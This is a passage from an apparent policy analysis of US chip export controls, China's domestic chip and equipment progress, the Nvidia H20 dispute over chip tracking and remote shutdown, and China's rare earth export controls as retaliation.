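Most of China's advanced chips come from SMIC, a partly state-owned manufacturer in Shanghai. It cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, because the Dutch government has not licensed ASML to ship one to China since 2019. Instead, it uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines, which takes longer and causes more defects. SMIC has used this method to make 7-nanometre-class chips since about 2022. In December 2025 the analysis company TechInsights found a Huawei phone chip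 made with a newer SMIC process. It placed the process in the 5-nanometre class, though the process is less dense than its equivalents from TSMC and Samsung.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters as much as the process. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's Ascend AI processors had reached nearly 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year before. Doubling the yield doubles the number of usable chips without new machines, so export controls on equipment cannot stop this kind of growth. SMIC publishes no yields for its advanced processes, and reports about them rest on unnamed sources.

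The newest figures for AI chips come from the market research company IDC and cover the first half of 2026. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent and Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). An investment firm's summary, AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), gives the number of chips:

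| Supplier | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 | −44% |
| Huawei | about 307,000 | 572,000 | +86% |
| All suppliers | not given | 2,008,000 | – |

In 2025, Huawei's growth made up for about half of Nvidia's decline, and other Chinese firms supplied much of the rest. Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon together made 95 per cent of the 1.016 million AI chips that were not graphics processors (the type Nvidia sells). This gave them 48 per cent of the whole market, before counting Chinese makers of graphics processors. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, also puts the domestic share above half.

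Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has said that the company's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures for the first half contradict him if he meant the number of chips sold, but he could be right about revenue or about more recent months.

Chip counts overstate both how much computing power China has replaced and how much it still buys from Nvidia. Faisal puts Nvidia's recent revenue from less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion a quarter. If sales were similar in the first half of the year, the average Nvidia chip sold there for about $7,000, a fraction of the price of an H200. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, has a TPP of about 12,000, less than a third of a Blackwell B200's. Chinese chips can also replace Nvidia's more easily for running finished models than for training them, and Li finds that Nvidia still dominates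 the training of the most advanced models.

Chips described as domestic can also contain foreign parts. Intermediaries ordered processors from TSMC for Huawei under another company's name, more than two million by most estimates, before TSMC discovered the scheme in late 2024. In 2025 TechInsights found parts made by TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix inside Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Some of Huawei's growth therefore came from foreign stock that it cannot replenish. It is unclear how much of that stock remained in 2026.

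Progress in equipment has been slower. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, puts China's self-sufficiency in chipmaking machines at 13.6 per cent in 2024, against a target of about 50 per cent for 2025. Chinese press reports claimed 35 per cent for 2025, but the same series gives 25 per cent for 2024, so the two sources probably define domestic equipment differently. By either measure, China missed its target by a wide margin. Neither measure shows how far China lags in lithography, where its share is close to zero.

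### Beijing's own restrictions

China now limits purchases of American chips even when the United States allows them. In August 2025, soon after sales of the H20 resumed, officials discouraged companies from buying it, saying they suspected that American chips could report their location or be shut down remotely. The Financial Times reported in September that the internet regulator had told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding must use only domestic AI chips, and that any less than 30 per cent complete must remove foreign chips. In December, Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers.

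These measures resemble the policy that Clayton and colleagues derive for a government expecting coercion, which is to restrict the hub state's product and subsidise the domestic alternative. The H200 is the clearest example. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026, according to Reuters, but Beijing approved purchases slowly and with conditions because it judged that the harm from dependence would outweigh the chips' benefits. That judgement may have had as much to do with protecting Huawei's sales as with security, and both motives lead to the same policy.

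### Separating the controls from earlier plans

China began trying to make its own chips long before 2018. A 2006 science plan funded work on chipmaking equipment, the first Big Fund was set up in 2014, and the Made in China 2025 programme of 2015 came with a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in chips. So a rise in subsidies or output after 2022 doesn't by itself show that the controls caused it.

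The three rounds of the Big Fund came about five years apart, as one would expect if the state was following its own schedule. Each was larger than the last, which could reflect the growing threat or simply a growing industry. Earlier results were poor. The research company IC Insights estimated that chips made in China met 12.7 per cent of Chinese demand in 2011 and only 16.7 per cent in 2021, and that foreign companies' plants in China made more than half of those chips.

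Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, offers a rough test, because it should have gained from any rush away from American machines. Its annual accounts give these revenues:

| Period | Revenue at start, billion yuan | Revenue at end, billion yuan | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018, mostly before the ZTE ban | 1.6 | 3.3 | 43% |
| 2018–2021, after ZTE and Huawei | 3.3 | 9.7 | 43% |
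| 2021–2024, including the 2022 rules | 9.7 | 29.8 | 46% |

Naura's sales grew almost equally fast in all three periods, with no obvious jump after the controls. But companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, and Naura might not have kept up 46 per cent growth from a base six times larger without the controls. One company is not enough to show whether the controls sped up growth, but the table is evidence against the stronger claim that they created China's equipment industry.

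Manufacturing processes allow a different comparison, of how many years SMIC trails TSMC.

| Process class | TSMC begins volume production | SMIC equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | late 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 | about 4 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | late 2025 | more than 5 years |

SMIC's lag grew by a year or more at the step where extreme ultraviolet machines become most useful. If SMIC would otherwise have stayed four years behind, the controls delayed it by at least a year. With free access to the machines it might have caught up, in which case the controls delayed it by more. Defects and low output add to the delay, since SMIC makes far fewer chips at these processes than TSMC did at the same stage. The Dutch refusal to supply the machines dates from 2019, so much of the effect comes from that decision rather than the rules of October 2022.

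### Studies of firms

Firm-level research measures the cost to American suppliers better than it measures Chinese substitution. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, used supplier-customer records to compare American firms whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with similar firms whose customers had not.

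The affected suppliers stopped selling to those customers, as the law intended, but they also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were under no restriction. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries. Over the 20 trading days around a listing, their shares lost about 2.5 per cent relative to the market, or about $857 million for the average firm and $130 billion in total. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell afterwards.

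The $130 billion measures what investors expected the suppliers to lose over all future years, not lost sales. The study also covers named Chinese firms, mostly before the country-wide chip rules took full effect. Even so, the broader retreat matters for a hub state because American companies gave up trade that their government had not asked them to abandon, and each lawful customer they dropped needed a new supplier.

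After the April 2025 licence requirement, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts it could no longer sell. It said it had also lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and forecast another $8 billion in lost sales for the next. Its revenue from China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, an average of $4.3 billion a quarter, compared with $2.4 billion more recently.

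The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that if American chipmakers lost the entire Chinese market, their sales would fall by about $77 billion in the first year and they would cut research spending by about a quarter. The estimate depends on the assumption that research spending falls along with sales. That link looks weak for now, since demand for AI chips outside China has exceeded what Nvidia can supply.

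Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei compared American and Chinese patents over two decades. In fields where the two countries' technologies moved apart, Chinese firms patented more but had lower productivity and market value. Much of the data predates the chip controls, but the results suggest that the number of patents or domestic chips can rise while the firms involved become less efficient, as in the economic model.

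### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it lacked. Before 2018, the state could finance a chip factory, but it could not easily make Alibaba or ByteDance buy an inferior chip. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and a rival chip is of little use until enough people write for it, just as a bank messaging network is of little use until enough banks join. Cutting China off made many companies switch to Chinese chips at about the same time. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Huawei's aim as making its Ascend chips able to run every AI model, and every developer forced to adapt a model for Ascend brings that aim closer.

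Khalid adds that American companies lose revenue that pays for research, while Beijing can cover its own firms' losses. He cites an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that each tightening led China to invest more. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia with an obvious interest in selling to China, has called the controls a failure for similar reasons. Cutting off supply also weakens a hub state's leverage. The state can bargain with the threat of a cutoff, but once it has carried out the threat, it has less to bargain with each year as the target adapts. The United States found this in 2026, when it offered the H200 and Beijing was slow to accept.

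Supporters reply that China was going to replace American chips whatever Washington did. Its targets for 2025 left no lasting place for foreign suppliers, and Chinese companies would have used imported machines to learn faster. They argue that continued sales would have produced the same rival sooner and given China better chips in the meantime. The controls delayed China during years when AI advanced quickly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Khalid himself accepts that the controls delayed China's access to the most advanced processes by several years.

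There is fairly strong evidence that the controls slowed Chinese production of the most advanced chips, since SMIC fell further behind and Chinese companies resorted to renting chips abroad. There is also strong evidence that the controls increased Chinese firms' use of domestic chips. In 2022, Nvidia supplied the great majority of China's AI chips and Beijing did not limit purchases of them. China's long-run independence depends on its ability to invent and build what it lacks, and it is much less certain that the controls increased that ability.

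Better data on equipment could help to settle whether American controls or Chinese state policy is driving self-reliance. Chinese chipmakers buy dozens of types of machine, and the American rules restrict some types tightly and leave others almost free. If the controls speed up self-reliance, the domestic share should have risen faster after October 2022 in the restricted types than in the others, relative to each type's earlier trend. If state policy drives it, the share should have risen at similar speeds in both groups. The comparison would have to allow for the restricted machines being the hardest to copy, and Beijing's 50 per cent rule will make data from 2026 onwards harder to interpret.

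A second test is what Chinese companies would buy if both governments let them choose. Orders for two million H200s suggest that they still preferred Nvidia in late 2025. If Beijing lifted its restrictions and they kept buying Huawei's Ascend chips, the controls would have done lasting damage to American leverage. If they went back to Nvidia, that would show the switch to domestic chips had depended on government orders, and China could reverse it in return for something it wanted. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects domestic suppliers to keep gaining market share. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to reach 90%. These forecasts don't show which chips the companies would choose freely, because both governments still restrict the trade.

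## The Nvidia H20 dispute over tracking and remote shutdown

Chinese officials said they suspected that Nvidia's H20 could be tracked and shut down remotely. Researchers call such functions hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are built into a chip or server and report on its use or location, or limit what it can do. Nobody has shown that the H20 contained one. The dispute is still the closest thing to a real test of how a state reacts when another government might control its imported chips, and a treaty that relied on control of compute could raise the same fear.

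### The American proposals

American lawmakers wanted to track chips because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and that they can be diverted at each sale.

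In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Days later Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and Foster co-sponsored the House version. The House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced chips before export.

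The bill left out Foster's start-up lock, but it directed the department to spend up to a year studying further functions, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The department could then require any function it considered appropriate. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that remote shutdown might follow tracking.

### The summons and the denial

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the American government would let it sell the H20 to China again. Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more of the chips from TSMC, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock, so it evidently expected strong demand. On 23 July the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

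On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and demanded an explanation of the H20's "backdoor safety risks", with supporting documents (Fortune, 2025). A back door is a hidden way into a system. According to the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the lawmakers' call to Cotton's bill.

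The regulator did not name the experts or publish any test of the chip. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the regulator had said both technologies were built into the H20, but in its statement the regulator only called them mature. That means Nvidia could add them, though they may not be in the chips already sold.

Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had back doors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips did not and should not have kill switches, because any built-in control also gives hackers a target. He aimed this argument at Washington as much as at Beijing. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in 1993 and would have held a key to. Researchers soon found flaws in it.

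Nvidia's denial could not settle the dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia's H100, from the same generation as the H20, carries cryptographic keys from manufacture and checks that its firmware has a valid signature before it starts. Cloud companies want these features because they keep intruders out, but the features also mean that a buyer can't easily replace the firmware or rule out that a later update will add tracking or remote shutdown.

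News from the United States added to the suspicion. In early August, White House adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing software and physical ways to track chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A week later, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, a story that Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) picked up. Those devices were in the packaging, and sometimes inside servers, and were not part of the chips' design.

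### What timed signals can show

The leading method for locating a chip relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends a challenge to the chip, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that only it holds. The server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and this one has to go there and back, so

distance ≤ 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

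If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in Malaysia after 8 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere farther north in China. A reply after 30 milliseconds is much less informative because it fits any distance up to 4,500 kilometres, which includes Malaysia and most of China. A congested line could easily cause such a delay.

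A smuggler in China could forward the challenge through a computer in Malaysia, but the extra distance would add a detectable delay. Another computer could answer in the chip's place only if someone had extracted the key. The easiest way to cheat is to disconnect the chip. Officials would then know that it had stopped responding, but they would need other means to find out why.

Tavenner reports that Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET reviewed methods of locating chips, including satellite positioning, inventory software and several kinds of inspection. They found that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The running costs of timed signals are small. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new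 export control battleground* cites an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

Timed signals don't interfere with a chip's computation. They give the hub state a weak form of the panopticon effect by revealing roughly where chips are and when they stop responding. Disabling a chip requires a different mechanism, such as a circuit that stops working unless it periodically receives new cryptographic authorization. Ansari considers software for timed signals achievable in the near term, but describes off-switches as plausible but still without working prototypes.

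Tracking and remote shutdown are separate functions, but engineers could connect them. Ansari describes a proposal, known as region locking, under which a chip that could not prove its location would stop working. If Ansari is right, the regulator was wrong to treat remote shutdown as a mature technology. It still had some reason to worry that tracking might lead to remote shutdown.

### What happened to purchases

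On 12 August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. Some officials asked companies why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. Later that month, Nvidia told several suppliers to stop work on the H20.

Nvidia's accounts show the collapse in sales. Revenue from China covers all its products there, including chips for gaming.

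| Nvidia's quarter | H20 revenue | All revenue from China | State of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | Licence needed from April |
| May–July 2025 | $0.65 billion, none from China | $2.8 billion | No licences until after the quarter ended |
| August–October 2025 | about $50 million | $3.0 billion | Some licences granted, Beijing discouraging purchases |

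Washington caused the first fall in H20 sales, but Chinese suspicion might explain why they did not recover. In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. It sold about $50 million. Kress blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. The American side was also slow, because the administration had not yet written rules for collecting its 15 per cent of the revenue.

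The Financial Times reported in October that China had sent customs officers to major ports to make sure that companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. The officers later began looking for smuggled advanced chips of every kind, a trade that American lawmakers also wanted to track.

The November guidance barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Most AI data centres had received some state funding, according to Reuters, which counted more than $100 billion since 2021 in its review of government tenders.

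China treated the more powerful H200 less consistently. In January 2026 Chinese customs told agents that the chip could not enter the country. Later that month, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner, Beijing let three of the largest technology companies buy it as officials tried to balance the need for computing power against support for Chinese chipmakers, but the permission did not last.

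### The bill in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, writes that the new text gives the Commerce Department a year, instead of 180 days, to impose the requirement. The department could also accept periodic audits in place of timed signals. Rehman objects that predictable audits would let a smuggler move chips back before inspectors arrive. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031.

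The revised bill also deals with remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that would hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would limit where a chip works). The department could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but the clause would not make kill switches illegal. Supporters have also not always distinguished tracking chips from denying access to them. In a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the chairman of the House's China committee praised the bill for "denying our adversaries access to computing power".

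Nvidia's position has become less clear. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

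As of 4 December, the bill and the MATCH Act were both in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, and the United States did not yet require exported chips to verify their location. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that a scandal over Jensen Huang's personal conduct had increased interest in such legislation. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but according to PBS News, he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was taking place.

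### Suspicion and industrial policy

The argument against blaming the tracking proposals is that China already wanted to stop buying American chips. In September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Bloomberg reported that, to help domestic chipmakers, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds that allowing H200 sales did not appear to alter China's push for its own chips.

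The regulator also had a record of raising security concerns at politically useful moments. In May 2023, seven months after the first country-wide American chip controls, it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by the American company Micron. It published no evidence then either. Officials asked companies why they couldn't buy Chinese chips instead, which had nothing to do with back doors. Chinese companies kept renting Nvidia chips in other countries, where a foreign provider can cut off a customer without any special hardware.

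Resentment may also have contributed to China's opposition to the H20. The day after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States was selling China its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that they helped turn regulators against the H20.

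Companies largely ignored the 2024 guidance asking them to support domestic suppliers, and Nvidia's sales in China stayed high until the licence requirement of April 2025. They largely obeyed the security regulator, which was backed by customs officers. The American proposals gave that regulator a public reason to act, and it cited them first. Its notices were also strictest for government and security work, as would be expected if the state truly feared remote shutdown.

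AMD, Nvidia's American rival, is a rough comparison because the Chip Security Act would also cover its chips, but the Chinese regulator had made no accusations about them. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD sold Chinese customers about $390 million worth of the MI308, a chip designed for China like the H20. This suggests that the accusation against the H20 mattered, though AMD said the orders dated from early 2025, before the dispute began.

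The proposals therefore probably brought forward and hardened a shift that Beijing already wanted. In the autumn of 2025, they could have cost Nvidia anywhere from almost nothing to the $2 billion to $5 billion in sales that Kress had hoped for. Any loss came before any American law required a tracking function, and there was no evidence of an off-switch in the chip. The later promise not to require kill switches did not bring buyers back.

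Countries without a chip industry to protect would give a cleaner test. If the Chip Security Act passes, buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia will have to decide whether to accept chips that the United States can locate. Transformer suggests that tracking could push foreign governments towards suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips are less capable. If these governments accepted less capable chips to avoid being tracked, protectionism could not explain their choice.

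## China's rare earth controls and retaliation between hub states

China controls a hub in the rare earth supply chain. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and small amounts of them go into the strong permanent magnets in electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and chipmaking machines. China mines about 60 per cent of the world's supply, refines about 90 per cent and makes more than 90 per cent of the magnets. Ore is fairly common elsewhere, but refining is dirty and earns little, so Western companies mostly gave it up in the 1990s and 2000s. Since 2023 Beijing has used this position to retaliate against American chip controls and tariffs, though it was first suspected of using it earlier, against Japan.

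### The 2010 cut in shipments to Japan

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain, and later that month Japanese traders reported that Chinese customs officers had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan. Alabaster (2010), in *China restarts rare earth shipments to Japan*, described a two-month "de facto ban" at a time when China produced 97 per cent of the world's rare earths.

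China denied ordering a halt, and the evidence is mixed. In July, before the collision, Beijing had cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, so buyers everywhere would have run short. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later examined Japanese port records and found no uniform drop in imports that autumn. But the traders' reports came from across the industry and began within about two weeks of the arrest.

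Japan released the captain on 24 September, days after the first reports of the disruption, while Japanese factories still had stocks of rare earths. China was also cancelling official meetings and holding four Japanese employees of a construction company, so the release is weak evidence of the power of rare earths. The disruption lasted until November, which suggests that freeing the captain was not its only aim. The best guess is that customs officials informally restricted shipments on top of a quota cut that Beijing wanted anyway. China never published a demand, so Japan had no terms to accept.

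### Fifteen years of Japanese diversification

Japan treated the episode as coercion and prepared for the next one. Davis and Notoya follow the effort over 15 years in *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. In the Khaleej Times copy of their story, Terazawa, a trade ministry official, recalls being criticised for seeking a package of just over $1 billion.

Much of Japan's effort went into Lynas, an Australian company that refines its ore in Malaysia. In 2011 the trading house Sojitz and JOGMEC, the state minerals agency, put $250 million into the company in return for long-term supply. Rare earth prices then collapsed, and Japanese lenders eased its loan terms to keep it in business. As a French Foreign Ministry review describes, Japan also paid for recycling and for materials that use fewer rare earths, and built up public and private stockpiles.

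China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 90 to 60 per cent, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). Nearly all of that fall had happened by around 2018, when the share was about 60 per cent, according to *Japan's new international resource strategy to secure rare metals* by the government's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy.

The formula that Clayton and colleagues use gives a rough estimate of how much Japan gained by cutting China's share of its rare earth supply from 90 to 60 per cent. With their elasticity of 6 for goods, losing a supplier with 90 per cent of the market raises a buyer's costs by 58 per cent, and losing one with 60 per cent raises them by 20 per cent. Japan therefore removed about two-thirds of the potential damage on average. But it still bought almost all of its heavy rare earths from China, chiefly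 dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong at high temperatures. In the formula, the cost increase grows without limit as the supplier's share approaches 100 per cent.

China's dominance in refining has limited Japan's efforts to diversify its supply. RUSI's *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance* credits Japan with helping to cut China's share of world rare earth mining from 95 to 60 per cent, while China kept nearly 90 per cent of processing. Japan was responsible for only part of the change in mining, because much of the new ore came from California and Myanmar, and most of that went to China for refining. Japan is still looking for other sources. According to the Lowy Institute, JOGMEC recently signed an agreement with the Brazilian state of Goiás, where a major mine opened in 2024.

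### From gallium to magnets

Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that a state needs domestic institutions as well as jurisdiction over a hub to use it against other states. In 2010 China relied on customs officers and deniable instructions. A 2020 export control law gave China a licensing system like the American one, and from 2023 China used that system within days of each new American or allied measure.

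| Measure against China | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July |
| American controls on memory and chipmaking machines, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States, 3 December |
| Broad American tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them, 4 April |
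| American rule extending trade blacklists to majority-owned subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | Five more rare earths, and control over some foreign-made goods, 9 October |

The controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics, did little damage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a total Chinese ban on both would cost the United States $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent of its output. Traders also got round the ban on antimony, which Reuters reported in 2025 was reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico.

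China's April 2025 rules applied to every country, and its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week. European parts makers reported that several production lines had shut, and that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the industry's several hundred licence applications. Japan had spent 15 years preparing, but Suzuki still halted production of the Swift there because China had restricted the elements that Japan had failed to replace.

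Licensing also gave China a panopticon. Companies complained that the commerce ministry required details of their customers and production processes before approving shipments. Officials can target future supply cuts more precisely if they know which factories need which magnets, and how soon.

### What Washington conceded

In May 2025 the United States cut the tariffs it had added that year on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 per cent, and China cut its own to 10. China's restrictions on magnet exports were only part of the reason, because tariffs that high were also stopping trade that American companies needed.

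The next two months are better evidence. Washington accused Beijing of holding back magnet licences and blocked sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve licences and the United States lifted all three restrictions. When sales of Nvidia's H20 resumed in July, Howard Lutnick said the chip had been part of the magnet deal. American officials had long insisted that export controls protected national security and were not negotiable.

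China's measures of October 2025 went further and copied the American foreign direct product rule. A magnet made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese materials made up 0.1 per cent or more of its value. Donald Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule for the same period. The United States also halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl and dropped port fees on Chinese ships.

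Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, considers the precedent more important in many ways than the tariffs, because the EU had accepted unequal terms and China had not. He also notes that China used its supply chains but not its large holdings of American bonds. He takes this as a sign that finance is harder to turn into leverage than people assume, a more sceptical view than Clayton and colleagues' estimates suggest.

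The truce has held, but only through short extensions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls by two months, to 10 January 2027. China has also suspended its separate ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

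China still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earth elements, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out. Rare earth shipments remain far below their earlier level, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In the report, Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, attributes this to China having learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. China has kept most of what it could withhold, whereas Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium before it knew what banking relief it would get and had little left to withhold when the relief fell short.

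### Nexperia

A smaller dispute began on 30 September 2025, when the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The government said Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was endangering the supply of chips to Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. A few days later, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive.

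Nexperia makes simple, cheap components such as diodes and transistors, many of which other companies also make. But carmakers need months to approve a replacement part. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Honda cut output in North America within weeks. China then allowed exports for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

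The company remained divided after the suspension. Nexperia's Chinese arm lost its supply of European wafers and replaced them with wafers from China. In November 2026 Nexperia sued its owner, Wingtech, for $2 billion in damages, alleging that Wingtech had built a rival supply chain (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan over the Dutch measures (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). The court has since ordered Wingtech not to interfere, and the officials it appointed to run Nexperia are looking for investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). The Dutch government stepped in to protect Europe's chip supply, but within weeks its action had interrupted that supply and started to split the company.

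### Western mines, refineries and magnet plants

The risk of low prices is the main obstacle to replacing Chinese refining. After the 2010 scare, prices soared and the American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California. Prices then fell as China exported more, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Investors remember this and expect that Chinese producers could undercut any new refinery.

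The United States has responded with guaranteed minimum prices. In July 2025 the Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, which now runs Mountain Pass, $110 a kilogram for ten years for its main product, a mixture of neodymium and praseodymium. The market price was then about $60. If it stayed there, the government would pay the company $50 a kilogram, or $150 million a year on 3,000 tonnes. The department also bought enough shares to become the largest shareholder and promised that buyers would take all the output of a new magnet plant. In February 2026 Vice-President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc of allies with minimum prices, and the administration announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals.

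| Stage | China's share | Main capacity elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 60% | Mountain Pass and Lynas's Australian mine, both operating |
| Refining | about 90% | Lynas in Malaysia, which added dysprosium in 2025; an Australian refinery, due in 2027 |
| Magnets | more than 90% | New plants in Estonia and South Carolina, opened in 2025; MP Materials' second plant, due in 2028 |

MP Materials expects to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year once its second plant is running, compared with the 58,000 tonnes or so that China exported in 2024. The International Energy Agency projected in 2024 that China would still refine 77 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2030, but the 2025 controls have since attracted new investment, so the real share may be lower. On the formula used above for Japan, a fall from 90 to 77 per cent would reduce the cost of losing Chinese supply from 58 to 34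 per cent, and heavy rare earths would again lag behind. Full replacement will probably not come until the later 2030s.

### When several states hold chokepoints

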